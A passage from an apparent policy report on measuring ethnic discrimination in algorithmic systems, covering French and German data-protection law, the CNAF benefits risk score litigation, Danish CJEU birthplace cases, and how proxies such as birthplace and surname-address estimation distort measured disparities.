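An employer may therefore let an employee tick "African continent" to describe how colleagues see her, but may not invite her to tick "Arab" to describe herself. The distinction is subtle, and the CNIL does not seem entirely comfortable with its own example. It advises employers to use open questions about perception and belonging, because people might interpret a list of answers as an ethno-racial classification. But someone has to group the open answers before they can be used as statistics, and careless grouping could produce the classification the employer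 was trying to avoid.

The CNIL also suggests combining questions. For instance, an employer could compare people born outside Europe who feel they belong to a group that suffers unequal treatment with those who do not. This is more precise than using birthplace alone, but it mixes a fact about a person's origin with an opinion about French society.

If the survey is not anonymous and collects sensitive data, the employer needs explicit consent. The CNIL accepts employees' consent here, with precautions, despite the European Data Protection Board's doubts about it. Employees must be able to skip any question, refusal must have no consequences, and participation must bring no reward. Nobody should keep a list of who took part, even to send reminders. This protects employees from pressure, but it removes one of the main ways to reduce the bias from selective refusal.

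The CNIL recommends that an outside intermediary run the survey. The employer should see only totals, with no results for groups below an agreed size. It may use the findings to change its recruitment or management policies, but never to make a decision about an individual, even a favourable one. The intermediary should delete the answers once it has turned them into statistics. The CNIL considers six months after the survey closes enough time to do this. The employer can keep the anonymous statistics indefinitely.

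A French employer thus cannot record ethnic origin in its personnel files. To find out whether its hiring software discriminates, it would have to survey applicants, because a staff survey would leave out the people the software rejected.

The 2025 recommendation does not cover applicants and predates Article 4a, but the two sets of rules seem compatible if the employer chooses its questions carefully. It could ask a sample of applicants where their parents were born, use codes to link the answers to the software's scores, and delete the answers after the test. Article 4a could provide the legal basis for using the answers as sensitive data, and the Constitutional Council has accepted studies based on geographic origin. Asking applicants to choose an ethnic group might satisfy Article 4a but would conflict with the 2007 decision. The same distinction between questions about birthplace and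 ethnic group should help a benefits office, if it has the legal power to question claimants.

### The French argument over ethnic categories

Supporters of the French approach argue that public institutions should treat people as citizens, not as members of ethnic groups. On this republican view, official categories could strengthen the divisions they describe, even if the state created them to fight discrimination. Another reason for opposing ethnic statistics is the memory of the Vichy regime, whose records of who was Jewish made deportation easier. Möschel notes that anti-racist organisations such as SOS Racisme and MRAP opposed them too. He thinks some of the distrust in 2007 arose because the research exception was in a restrictive immigration bill, and that supporters of the exception might have fared better with a dedicated anti-discrimination law.

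The French state tries to reduce inequality between places. Since the early 1980s it has given extra help to schools in designated zones, many of which have large immigrant populations. In 2001 Sciences Po, a selective university in Paris, started a separate admissions procedure for pupils from seven such schools, and by 2007 the procedure covered 56. Möschel describes territorial measures as a partial substitute for policies based on ethnicity. They can help people without classifying them by ethnicity, but they miss members of minorities who live elsewhere, and they provide no evidence of whether an employer treats two applicants from the same street differently.

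The demographer Patrick Simon is among the best-known advocates of measurement. Simon (2008) connects French social scientists' reluctance to record ethnicity with a republican ideal of "indifference to differences", which aimed to unify the nation by making cultural differences less visible. He regards statistical categories as conventions that shape both what researchers can study and whom policies address. On that view, leaving out a category also affects research and policy. Möschel reports that Simon had earlier argued that nobody could seriously study discrimination without ethnic statistics. The success of the Trajectories and Origins survey, on which Simon has worked, suggests that this claim was too strong, although the survey cannot replace data on the decisions of a particular employer or agency.

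President Nicolas Sarkozy favoured positive action and planned to amend the constitution to make it easier, but Jugnot records that he had to give up this plan by the end of 2008. In March 2009 his commissioner for diversity, Yazid Sabeg, appointed a committee on measuring diversity and discrimination, known as Comedd. François Héran, the director of INED, chaired it. Sabbagh (2009) reports that opponents of ethnic statistics mobilised as soon as Comedd was set up. The demographer Hervé Le Bras helped to create a rival committee, Carsed.

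The committee reported in February 2010. According to the CCME's *Un rapport consensuel sur les statistiques ethniques*, a press article from the time, the committee concluded that France needed no new law because existing tools were sufficient if researchers used such statistics in a "reasoned" way that varied with the purpose. This was a moderate conclusion, but opponents could point out that the committee was not made up of outsiders, since its two rapporteurs, named in the report by Comedd, were Simon and Anne Debet, who had led the CNIL working group on diversity statistics.

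If the winner of the presidential election due in 2027 wanted official ethnic categories, they would face the same difficulty as Sarkozy. They would need either a constitutional amendment or a decision by the Constitutional Council to depart from what it said in 2007. An amendment must pass both houses of parliament in identical terms and then win either a referendum or a three-fifths majority of the two houses together. Asking more questions about birthplace requires no constitutional change, and the 2025 census has already moved in that direction.

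### The family benefits agency's risk score

France has a real system that resembles the invented benefits office in the earlier examples. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates risk scores for claimants, which its local branches use to choose whom to check. According to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people each month and produces over 13 million scores.

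The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of earlier models and published its analysis in November 2023. The deputy Catherine Couturier summarised the method for the government in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. The program gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds up the coefficients, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the conversion uses the standard logistic formula, a characteristic with the highest coefficient would raise a claimant's score of 0.10 to about 0.21, and one with the lowest would reduce it to about 0.05.

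The campaigners could therefore establish which recorded characteristics make a claimant look riskier. These include low income, unemployment, and receiving either the minimum income benefit or the allowance for disabled adults. They only had to change one of these for an imaginary claimant and recalculate the score. This is strong evidence on disability and economic hardship, both of which French anti-discrimination law covers. It does not show how many real claimants in each group the agency selects, because that also depends on how the characteristics combine across the population.

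The same method does not work for ethnic origin, because the code has no entry for origin that could be changed. The campaigners also had no file that linked claimants' scores to their origin. The groups challenging the system include Gisti, which defends immigrants' rights, and Romeurope, which works with Roma. They have good reason to suspect that a score based on poverty falls more heavily on the people they represent, but they cannot prove it from the code alone.

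CNAF is better placed to find out because French social security numbers contain a code for the holder's place of birth, including the country for people born abroad. The agency could therefore compare the scores of claimants born in France, elsewhere in Europe and outside Europe without sending out questionnaires. It would need a legal basis for this use of birthplace, which Article 4a might provide if the scoring system qualifies as AI. The comparison would not identify French-born children of immigrants. Statisticians might eventually identify them by matching a sample of benefit files with census answers on parents' birthplace, under strict controls.

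The Dutch study of student grant checks made this kind of comparison using migration background, which is based on birthplace, instead of an ethnic classification. The 2007 decision does not appear to rule out such a test in France. The constitutional limit can explain why French auditors lack an ethnic category, but it is a weak reason for never comparing claimants by birthplace.

CNAF introduced a new version of its model in January 2026. CNAF (2026) describes a mainly risk-based approach, in which the branches find cases through the score, inconsistencies in claimants' files and reports from other organisations. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents an ethics committee and a charter as safeguards, and calls the new algorithm more transparent.

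According to minutes in CNAF (2025), an ethics working group advising the agency heard in November 2025 that targeting models across Europe were likely to face legal challenges and that a debate about random checks would be difficult to avoid. The group also discussed the risk that a court might treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determined the outcome, even though an official took part.

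On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the agency's refusal to abandon the scoring system (case 498440). They relied on data protection law and the principle of non-discrimination. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that the coalition has given the court an internal study from 2025 in which CNAF acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

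The parties have also argued about access to the code. CNAF published the new model's code on 15 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained in further observations to the court that five days later the agency was still defending the secrecy of its "current" code, without mentioning that it had just published a new version. The published code makes it easier to test the new model with imaginary claimants.

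According to Solidaires (2026), the Conseil d'État told the applicants in January 2026 that the written phase would end that month, and they expected a public hearing in the spring. The applicants want the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation would apply in every member state. The Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, has intervened in the case. Its *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), published in April, describes an "industrialisation" of fraud checks, in which benefit agencies match more of each other's data and are strongly encouraged to use algorithms. The applicants could win on disability or data protection alone, and the court would then not need to decide whether the score also disadvantages people of particular ethnic origins.

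## Germany: no statutory ban and no ethnic statistics

Germany has no equivalent of the French Constitutional Council's 2007 decision. Employers, researchers and public offices may ask people about their ethnic origin if the GDPR and Germany's data protection act allow it. Official statistics contain no ethnic data because the state has chosen not to collect it. German auditors therefore face much the same lack of data as French ones, but the German parliament could begin to address it with an ordinary law.

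### What German law allows

Article 3(3) of the German constitution forbids favouring or disadvantaging anyone because of their parentage, "race", language, homeland or origin. It does not mention recording these characteristics. The constitution does expressly let authorities ask about membership of a religious community if a statistical survey ordered by law requires it.

Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act contains a research exception similar to the Dutch one. Researchers and statisticians may process special categories of data without consent if their work requires it and their interest in processing the data considerably outweighs the interest of the people concerned in preventing it. They must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose of the work allows. Both exceptions are more useful to universities than to companies testing their own products.

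Large official surveys need a statute that lists their questions. The act governing the microcensus, a yearly survey of about 1% of the population, requires questions on citizenship and birthplace but none on ethnic origin. Parliament could add such a question without amending the constitution, though answering it would probably be voluntary.

The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) of 2006 implements the Racial Equality Directive, mainly in employment and private law. It does not ban collecting ethnic data. A German version of the invented benefits office would largely fall outside the AGG, because social benefits have separate rules. In 2020 Berlin passed its own anti-discrimination act for its public authorities. According to a motion in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, existing law protects people less well against the state, because they usually bear the full burden of proof and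 must also show that an official was at fault.

### Persecution by register

Germans who object to ethnic records can cite the Nazi state's use of them. The 1933 census recorded religion. The May 1939 census added a card, returned in a sealed envelope, on which people stated whether each of their four grandparents was Jewish "by race". The answers therefore also identified Christians and people of no religion whom the regime classed as Jewish.

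Historians disagree about how directly the census served the deportations. Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth described it in 1984 as part of a comprehensive system of registration. Jutta Wietog later studied the statistical office's files and found that the Gestapo drew up its deportation lists mainly from other sources, such as the records of Jewish organisations. If Wietog is right, the main danger came from administrative files with names and addresses, and strict census confidentiality would not have removed that danger.

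Researchers themselves registered Sinti and Roma. From 1936, a unit under the psychiatrist Robert Ritter compiled family trees, measured people and wrote some 24,000 assessments of whether someone counted as a "Gypsy". The police used these assessments to select people for deportation to Auschwitz. Bavarian police drew on Nazi files for a special register of "travellers", which they kept well into the 1960s.

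### The census judgment of 1983

West Germany planned a census for April 1983, but many people threatened to boycott it, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended it two weeks before it was due to start. In its judgment of 15 December 1983, the Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personality. This right lets people decide, in principle, who uses their personal data and for what. The state can restrict it only through a clear and proportionate law.

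The Court accepted most of the planned questions, including one on membership of a religious community. It objected mainly to rules that would have let municipalities use census answers to correct their registers of residents. People had to answer truthfully, so the state could not use their answers for administrative decisions about them. The census went ahead in 1987 under a revised law.

The judgment, though often mentioned in this context, therefore does not prohibit ethnic statistics, but it does require a strict separation between statistics and administration. A benefits office could not receive claimants' census answers, even to check its system for bias. A law could allow the benefits office to send its decisions to the statistical office and get back only totals by group. Investigators found the disparity in the Dutch student grant checks in roughly this way.

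Germany's statistics office, however, does not have data on origin for the whole population, as the Dutch one did. If a benefit office had 10,000 claimants, the microcensus would cover only about 100 of them. If a fifth of those 100 belonged to a minority, the comparison would include only 20 minority claimants.

### Minority organisations on both sides

The Central Council of German Sinti and Roma opposes official records of who belongs to the minority, even if they are meant to help. It cites the history of registration and the principle that people may decide for themselves whether to declare that they belong to a national minority. The authorities may not check such a declaration. An official ethnic category would be hard to reconcile with that principle if people had to answer or if officials could correct their answers.

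Several Black and migrant organisations want more data, among them Each One Teach One (EOTO), a Black community organisation in Berlin. They argue that without figures, politicians can treat racism as a series of isolated incidents. They ask for anonymous, voluntary surveys rather than a state register. Respondents would describe themselves, and the communities concerned would help write the questions and interpret the results.

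Neither side wants ethnicity recorded in administrative files, but they disagree about whether a safe survey is possible and who should control it. In 2021 RomnoKher, an organisation run by Sinti and Roma, published a study based on interviews with 614 Sinti and Roma about education and work. Many of the interviewers were also Sinti or Roma.

General surveys would be a poor alternative for a group as small as the German Sinti and Roma. Estimates often put their number at about 70,000, so a random sample of 10,000 residents would include about eight of them.

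In June 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, proposed replacing the ground of "race" in the AGG with "racist, antisemitic or antigypsyist attributions". This would have shifted the focus from what people are to how others classify them. In its reply (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government rejected the change, partly because the Racial Equality Directive itself uses the term "race". The distinction is also useful for surveys. A man who considers himself simply German may still lose a flat because the landlord thinks he is Turkish, and a survey that asks only how he describes himself could miss the reason.

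### Migration background and immigration history

German statistics long distinguished only between citizens and foreigners, so they did not show which citizens were naturalised immigrants or ethnic Germans who had moved from the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In 2005 the microcensus introduced the category "migration background". Under the current definition, people have a migration background if they or at least one parent did not acquire German citizenship at birth.

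In 2021 an expert commission appointed by the federal government recommended abandoning the term "migration background", which many of the people it described found stigmatising. The Federal Statistical Office has since added the category "immigration history", which covers people who have immigrated to what is now Germany since 1950 or whose parents both did. The office counts people with only one immigrant parent separately and still publishes figures for migration background.

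In 2024 about 25 million people, or 30% of the population, had a migration background, and about 21 million, or a quarter, had an immigration history. Roughly four million more had one immigrant parent. The two categories treat some families quite differently:

| Person | Migration background | Immigration history |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who moved from Syria as an adult | Yes | Yes |
| Man born in Munich whose parents both moved from Austria | Yes | Yes |
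| Woman born in Hamburg to a German mother and a father who moved from Ghana | Yes | No |
| Man born in Cologne whose parents were born there as Turkish citizens | Yes | No |
| Black woman whose parents were both born in Germany as German citizens | No | No |
| German Sinto whose family has lived in Germany for centuries | No | No |

Neither category includes the last two people, who can face racial discrimination all their lives, but both include the Austrians' son. The newer category also leaves out more people whom others may see as foreign, because it excludes most grandchildren of immigrants and everyone with only one immigrant parent. It describes immigration more consistently, but an auditor looking for racism would usually prefer the older category.

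Even the migration background category will include fewer descendants of immigrants over time. Since 2000, many children of foreign parents have acquired German citizenship at birth. They still have a migration background, but their own children will not if the other parent was also German from birth. An audit based on either category can therefore understate or miss a disparity between ethnic groups.

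### The Afrozensus and the racism monitor

EOTO and Citizens For Europe carried out the Afrozensus, the first large survey of Black, African and Afrodiasporic people in Germany. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Germany's equality body, funded the survey. In the summer of 2020, the organisers invited people, mainly through community networks, to complete an online questionnaire, and they analysed 5,793 responses. Participants could describe themselves in several ways and did not have to fit a single official category.

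More than 90% of respondents reported that people had touched their hair without asking, and over half said strangers had asked them whether they sold drugs. Questions about birthplace would not reveal such treatment. But the answers don't show how common it is among the estimated million or more people of African descent in Germany. Nobody had a list from which to draw a random sample, and people who care about racism or belong to community organisations were probably more likely to take part.

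DeZIM, a research institute on integration and migration, has run the National Discrimination and Racism Monitor since 2020 with federal funding. The monitor's first study, published in 2022, was a telephone survey of about 5,000 people, 22% of whom said they had experienced racism themselves.

For later studies, DeZIM drew people at random from municipal residents' registers. An ordinary random sample would contain few Black, Asian or Muslim respondents, so DeZIM used names to invite more people who were likely to belong to these groups. The names affected only the invitations, and respondents chose their own groups in the questionnaire. DeZIM then weighted the answers to correct for inviting people with such names at a higher rate.

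More than 21,000 people took part in the survey for the 2023 report. In a 2025 report, based on almost 10,000 respondents, 54% of those the researchers classed as exposed to racism reported discrimination at least once a month. This includes everyday slights, such as disrespectful treatment, as well as conduct that might breach the AGG. In January 2026 a deputy told a committee of Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, that DeZIM had found Black and Muslim people to be particularly affected in housing.

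Researchers can generalize from the monitor to the whole country, but not from the Afrozensus, although the monitor's results can also be distorted if some kinds of people are more likely to refuse to take part. The Afrozensus gives more detail about differences among Black people. Like France's Trajectories and Origins survey, both can help an auditor decide where to look for discrimination, but neither can be used to test a particular system.

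### Jobseeker profiling by nationality

Public employment services in several countries use statistical models to predict who will remain out of work for a long time. Kern, Bach and colleagues (*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, 2021) built such models for Germany from the employment histories that the employment service routinely collects. They compared the models' accuracy and their effects on different groups, and found that fairness depended heavily on how the service would use the predictions.

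An invented example shows why. A model sorts 1,000 jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment:

| Predicted risk | German citizens (800) | Foreign citizens (200) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Medium | 400 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Low | 320 (40%) | 60 (30%) |

If the service offers extra training to everyone at high risk, foreign citizens are three times as likely as German citizens to get it. If it concentrates on people at medium risk, because it thinks training will help them most, German citizens are more likely to get it. The predictions are identical in both cases, so an auditor who examined only the model would not know which group was at a disadvantage, or whether selection was an advantage or, as in the benefits example, a burden.

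*The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, a 2023 paper by Bach, Kern and colleagues on the same kind of data, found that the models also differed considerably in whom they classed as high-risk. A service could therefore choose a model for its accuracy without noticing that another would have led it to help different people.

The employment histories record citizenship but not ethnic origin, so they allow little more than a comparison between Germans and foreigners. About half of the people with a migration background are German citizens. They would be in the left-hand column of the table above, together with Black Germans and German Sinti and Roma. A model could disadvantage all of them without creating a gap between the two columns.

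The Federal Employment Agency could do somewhat better. Section 281 of the third book of the Social Code requires it to ask about migration background for its labour market statistics. Answering is voluntary, and the agency must store the answers separately and use them only for statistical purposes. Comparing a profiling model's results by migration background seems compatible with that restriction, provided caseworkers never see the individual answers. The comparison would still miss people like the last two in the earlier table, but it would distinguish many German citizens of immigrant descent from everyone else.

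### The flat-seeker who changed her name

A woman looking for a flat recently proved ethnic discrimination in Germany's highest civil court without statistics. An estate agent had repeatedly rejected her online requests for viewings when she gave non-German names, but offered her appointments when she used German names such as "Schmidt". According to BUG's *ethnic discrimination*, a collection of German cases, the requests gave the same income, employment status and household size.

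On 29 January 2026, in case I ZR 129/25, the Federal Court of Justice held that these results were sufficient evidence of discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The regional court in Darmstadt had awarded the woman €3,000, and the Federal Court rejected the agent's appeal in full, as The African Courier reported. The false names did not count against her because, according to Kirschner (2026), she really wanted to rent a flat. It is less certain how the court would treat a campaign group that sent enquiries without intending to rent.

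Lower courts had accepted similar evidence before. In 2017 a Hamburg court awarded a woman three months' rent in compensation after her son had sent enquiries under invented German and Turkish names. The more important change in 2026 was that the AGG now applies directly to an agent who selects prospective tenants. In a case from Aachen that ended in 2010, the courts had held that a property manager could not owe compensation under the AGG because only the landlord was offering the lease. The couple won €2,500 each, but only under the general law protecting personal dignity. BUG points out that digital platforms also select many prospective tenants, so the 2026 ruling may help people whom a platform's software has turned down.

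Situation testing of this kind works if a person can send nearly identical requests and see the replies. A jobseeker cannot do this with the employment service, because they cannot register repeatedly under different identities. The testing also reveals whether the name affects the reply, but would not reveal a system that disadvantages people because of their district, which stays the same when the name changes.

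One successful claim is also weak evidence about the housing market as a whole. In April 2026 a member of Bavaria's parliament asked the state government what it knew about discrimination by estate agents and whether it collected data on the unequal treatment of minorities. The housing ministry replied that it had no findings, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 28.04.2026* (2026).

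### Information rights and the reform of the AGG

People who cannot run such a test need information from whoever operates the system. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency commissioned a legal opinion on this problem from two law professors, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, titled *Das Allgemeine Gleichbehandlungsgesetz und der Schutz vor Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme* (2023). When it published the opinion, the agency called for the AGG to cover discrimination by automated systems expressly. It also wanted operators to disclose which data their systems use and how those systems work, and claimants to be able to prove their case more easily. It sought powers for itself to obtain information and investigate.

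Section 22 of the AGG contains the German rule on shifting the burden of proof, but a rejected applicant may not know enough to use it. She also has little time to find out more, because she must normally assert her claim within two months of receiving the rejection.

In 2026 the federal government introduced a reform bill, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*. It would extend the two-month deadline to four months, allow the Anti-Discrimination Agency to assist claimants at court hearings, and set up a free conciliation service at the agency. If the parties could not agree, a conciliator would set out the facts, give a legal assessment and propose a non-binding solution. None of the bill's articles deals with algorithms or ethnic data.

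The conciliator could ask an employer or landlord for documents and require information from other public bodies. This is the closest the bill comes to the information right the agency wanted. But the Bundesrat objected that the bill provides no way to enforce a request to the respondent, so the procedure would probably fail if the respondent refused to cooperate. The government expects only about 480 applications a year across all grounds of discrimination.

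The Bundesrat also asked the government to examine how the AGG could protect people effectively against algorithmic discrimination. It noted that the Act does not define it and suggested looking at the rules on proof. The government replied on 24 June 2026 that the AGG is technology-neutral because an unjustified disadvantage is unlawful whether a person or an AI system causes it. It saw no current need to change section 22, which contains the rules on proof.

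The government conceded that people usually do not know how a system works and cannot fully meet their burden of proof. It relied on a doctrine that German courts use when one side has information the other lacks. The side with the information must explain the facts in detail, or the court can treat the other side's account as admitted. The government wanted to wait to see how courts apply this doctrine to algorithms.

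Waiting for case law makes sense if enough people sue, but Germany reported no cases on algorithmic discrimination to the European Commission for its 2026 review. The doctrine also works best for facts about the claimant's own case. An employer could explain how its software scored one applicant without knowing how it scores applicants of different ethnic origins.

The government also pointed to Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. That right offers less protection when an official or recruiter uses a score but makes the final decision. Article 22 does not require anyone to compare groups.

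The responsible ministry's FAQ on the bill described the changes as selective improvements (BMBFSFJ's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes FAQ* (2026)). Civil rights lawyers at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte welcomed the parts of the April draft that implement EU directives but complained that the government had shown no initiative of its own on the systemic problems in German anti-discrimination law (GFF (2026)).

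The bill was supposed to take effect on 19 June 2026, the deadline for implementing two EU directives on equality bodies. According to von Stosch's *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* (2026), the Bundestag gave it a first reading that month and sent it to the legal affairs committee, which held a public hearing on 5 October. It was still a draft on 11 November, when Lorch and Streitbörger criticised it in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (2026) for ignoring algorithmic discrimination. Their example was a Black courier whose delivery company locked him out of his work account because its face recognition software failed to recognise him. He at least knew that something had gone wrong, and could have asked white colleagues whether the software recognised them.

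## Birthplace, nationality, names and postcodes as proxies for ethnic origin

Auditors who have no data on ethnic origin often compare people by a proxy such as birthplace. In the Dutch student grant case, the agency's selection criteria, such as distance from the parents' home, also acted as proxies because they correlated with migration background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors measured the effect using totals on students' country of birth and country of origin, which only approximate ethnic origin.

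The same proxy can be used to discriminate or to check for discrimination. A benefits office that uses birthplace to choose whom to investigate may be discriminating. An auditor can use birthplace to compare how often the office investigates people born in different countries, and nobody is investigated as a result. Proxies in an algorithm are often ordinary business data. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) lists postcode, employment history and spending patterns as inputs that can stand in for race in credit scoring. An auditor needs a proxy that correlates closely with ethnic origin, because a weak one can hide most of a disparity.

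### Two Danish cases on birthplace

In two Danish cases, the Court of Justice has considered whether a rule based on birthplace concerns ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), case C-668/15, Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina who had lived in Denmark since 1993, applied for a car loan with his Danish-born partner. They sent copies of their driving licences, which gave their birthplaces but not their nationality. The lender asked only Huskic for a passport or residence permit as well, because its rules required further proof of identity from people whose licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association.

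Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded Huskic compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but thought the discrimination was direct. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It held that birthplace might be one factor in determining a person's ethnic origin but cannot establish it on its own, partly because one cannot presume that each state has only one ethnic group. Since the finding of discrimination rested on birthplace alone, the practice was not directly based on ethnic origin.

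The Court's reasoning on indirect discrimination caused more difficulty. One argument was that the lender's rule favoured people of Danish ethnicity, whatever Huskic's ethnic origin. The Court replied that the rule applied equally to everyone born outside the EU and EFTA, whereas the Directive required a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin. It also wanted a concrete comparison rather than a general claim that birthplace tends to affect some ethnic groups more than others. On this reasoning, a rule could escape challenge because it burdened too many ethnic groups. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, reports wide criticism of the suggestion that only ethnically homogeneous groups could rely on the Directive.

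The Court returned to the question on 18 December 2025 in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab*, case C-417/23, about the Danish housing law. The law applies to estates that meet at least two of four criteria on employment, crime, education and income. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of an estate's residents for five years, the municipality and the housing association must plan to reduce public family housing to at most 40% of the homes there by 2030. This can mean ending people's leases. An estate with the same social problems but a smaller share of these residents does not have this obligation. In Ringparken, one of the two estates in the case, the share was 55.6%.

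The Court repeated that neither birthplace nor nationality is enough by itself to establish ethnic origin. But the Danish category combines residents' birthplaces, their parents' birthplaces and nationality, and a list of "Western" countries that includes Australia and New Zealand but not Japan. The Court held that such a combination could amount to a distinction based on ethnic origin even though each part was neutral. The Danish court could also consider the documents that preceded the law, one of which described how Denmark's "ethnic composition" had changed.

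The Court also held that a disadvantage need not fall on a single ethnic group. Otherwise a rule could fall outside the Directive because it treated several groups equally badly. The Court pointed out that in *Feryn*, the director's refusal to hire "immigrants" had covered practically all foreigners. It added that only some language versions of the Directive refer to people of a "particular" ethnic origin when they define indirect discrimination; the English version does not.

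*Slagelse* does not overrule *Jyske Finans*, which it cites several times. A lender that based the same request on birthplace alone would probably still not be discriminating directly. But a customer claiming indirect discrimination could now rely on a disadvantage shared by Bosnians, Somalis and Vietnamese people, though they would still have to show how the birthplace rule affected ethnic groups. An algorithm that combines birthplace with language and parents' nationality is legally riskier than one that uses birthplace alone, because the combination is closer to the Court's idea of ethnic origin.

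The judgment has not yet helped tenants in Denmark's highest court. According to Østre Landsret (2023), the Danish high court that referred the case, the Supreme Court had put seven similar cases on hold until the answer came. On 23 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on evictions from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør that was not part of the *Slagelse* case. Its announcement, Højesteret's *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), states that the law's use of the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The summary quoted in B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026) is more cautious on indirect discrimination, reporting that the court found no information in the case that would support such a finding about the evictions. A claimant may therefore be allowed to group several ethnic origins and still lose for lack of evidence.

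An audit can provide the concrete figures that were missing from the argument in *Jyske Finans*. But if it compares people by birthplace, the gap it finds may differ considerably from the gap between ethnic groups.

### How a proxy can hide part of the gap

In the invented benefits office, the system flags 18% of 2,000 minority claimants and 8% of 8,000 others. Suppose the auditor knows only whether each claimant was born abroad, as 60% of the minority claimants and 5% of the others were.

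| Birthplace | Minority | Others | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 1,200 | 400 | 248 | 15.5% |
| In the country | 800 | 7,600 | 752 | 9.0% |

The auditor sees only the last two columns and finds a gap of about 6.5 points instead of 10, and a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2.25. The proxy misclassifies 400 other claimants as minority and 800 minority claimants as other, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

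A short formula gives the size of this error. Let m be the rate at which the system flags minority claimants and o the rate for the others. Let a be the share of people in the proxy group who really belong to the minority, and b the share of everyone else who really belong to the majority. Then:

- rate in the proxy group = a × m + (1 − a) × o
- rate among everyone else = (1 − b) × m + b × o

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

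measured gap = (m − o) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is 1,200 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75 and b is 7,600 ÷ 8,400 = 0.905. The measured gap is therefore the true gap of 10 points multiplied by 0.75 + 0.905 − 1 = 0.655. This factor would be 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a proxy unrelated to origin, in which case the auditor would find no gap.

An auditor who knows a and b, perhaps from a survey, can recover the ten points by dividing 6.5 by 0.655. This also magnifies the random error, so the 95% confidence interval would be about 7 to 13 points, compared with 8 to 12 if the auditor knew everyone's origin. It would be wider still if a and b were estimates.

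The factor also depends on the share of claimants who belong to the minority. If they made up only 5% of the 10,000 claimants, the same proxy would have a factor of about 0.37, and the measured gap would be 3.7 points. An agency that compared its branches by birthplace would find smaller gaps in regions with few minority residents, even if its system treated people the same way everywhere. It should not use factors from a national survey to correct local results.

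All of this assumes that, within each origin group, claimants born abroad are as likely to be flagged for investigation as those born in the country. Real systems often violate this assumption.

### How a proxy can exaggerate the gap

Suppose instead that the system uses birthplace as an input. It flags 25.3% of claimants born abroad and 7.1% of everyone else, regardless of ethnic origin. The rates for the two origin groups are then:

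- minority: 0.60 × 25.3% + 0.40 × 7.1% ≈ 18%
- others: 0.05 × 25.3% + 0.95 × 7.1% ≈ 8%

The true gap is again ten points, but an auditor who compares claimants by birthplace finds a gap of 25.3 − 7.1 = 18.2 points. The earlier correction would increase the error, because dividing 18.2 by 0.655 gives almost 28 points.

When flagging depends only on birthplace, the auditor has to multiply the measured gap by the difference between the two groups' shares born abroad, 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which gives the correct ten points. A measured gap of 6.5 points could therefore correspond to a true gap of ten points if birthplace has no separate effect on flagging, or about 3.6 points if flagging depends only on birthplace.

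An auditor with access to the system can check whether it uses birthplace or something closely tied to it, such as years of residence or recorded employment in the country. If it does, the measured gap is still useful evidence of how the system treats immigrants, but not a reliable estimate of the gap between ethnic groups. An auditor without access could ask a small sample of claimants about their ethnic origin and compare flag rates by birthplace within each group.

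### Estimating origin from names and addresses

US lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants about their race. To look for discrimination in these loans, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. BISG uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a particular racial or ethnic group.

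The calculation starts with the surname. If 40% of people with a claimant's surname belong to the minority, the odds that she does are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Her address then changes these odds. In the benefits example, 65% of minority claimants live in the listed districts, compared with 15% of other claimants. If she lives there, the odds rise to 0.67 × 0.65 ÷ 0.15 = 2.9, a probability of 74%. If she lives elsewhere, they fall to 0.67 × 0.35 ÷ 0.85 = 0.27, or 22%.

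The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. If the claimant lived in one of the listed districts but most minority members with this surname lived elsewhere, the method would overestimate the probability that the claimant belongs to the minority.

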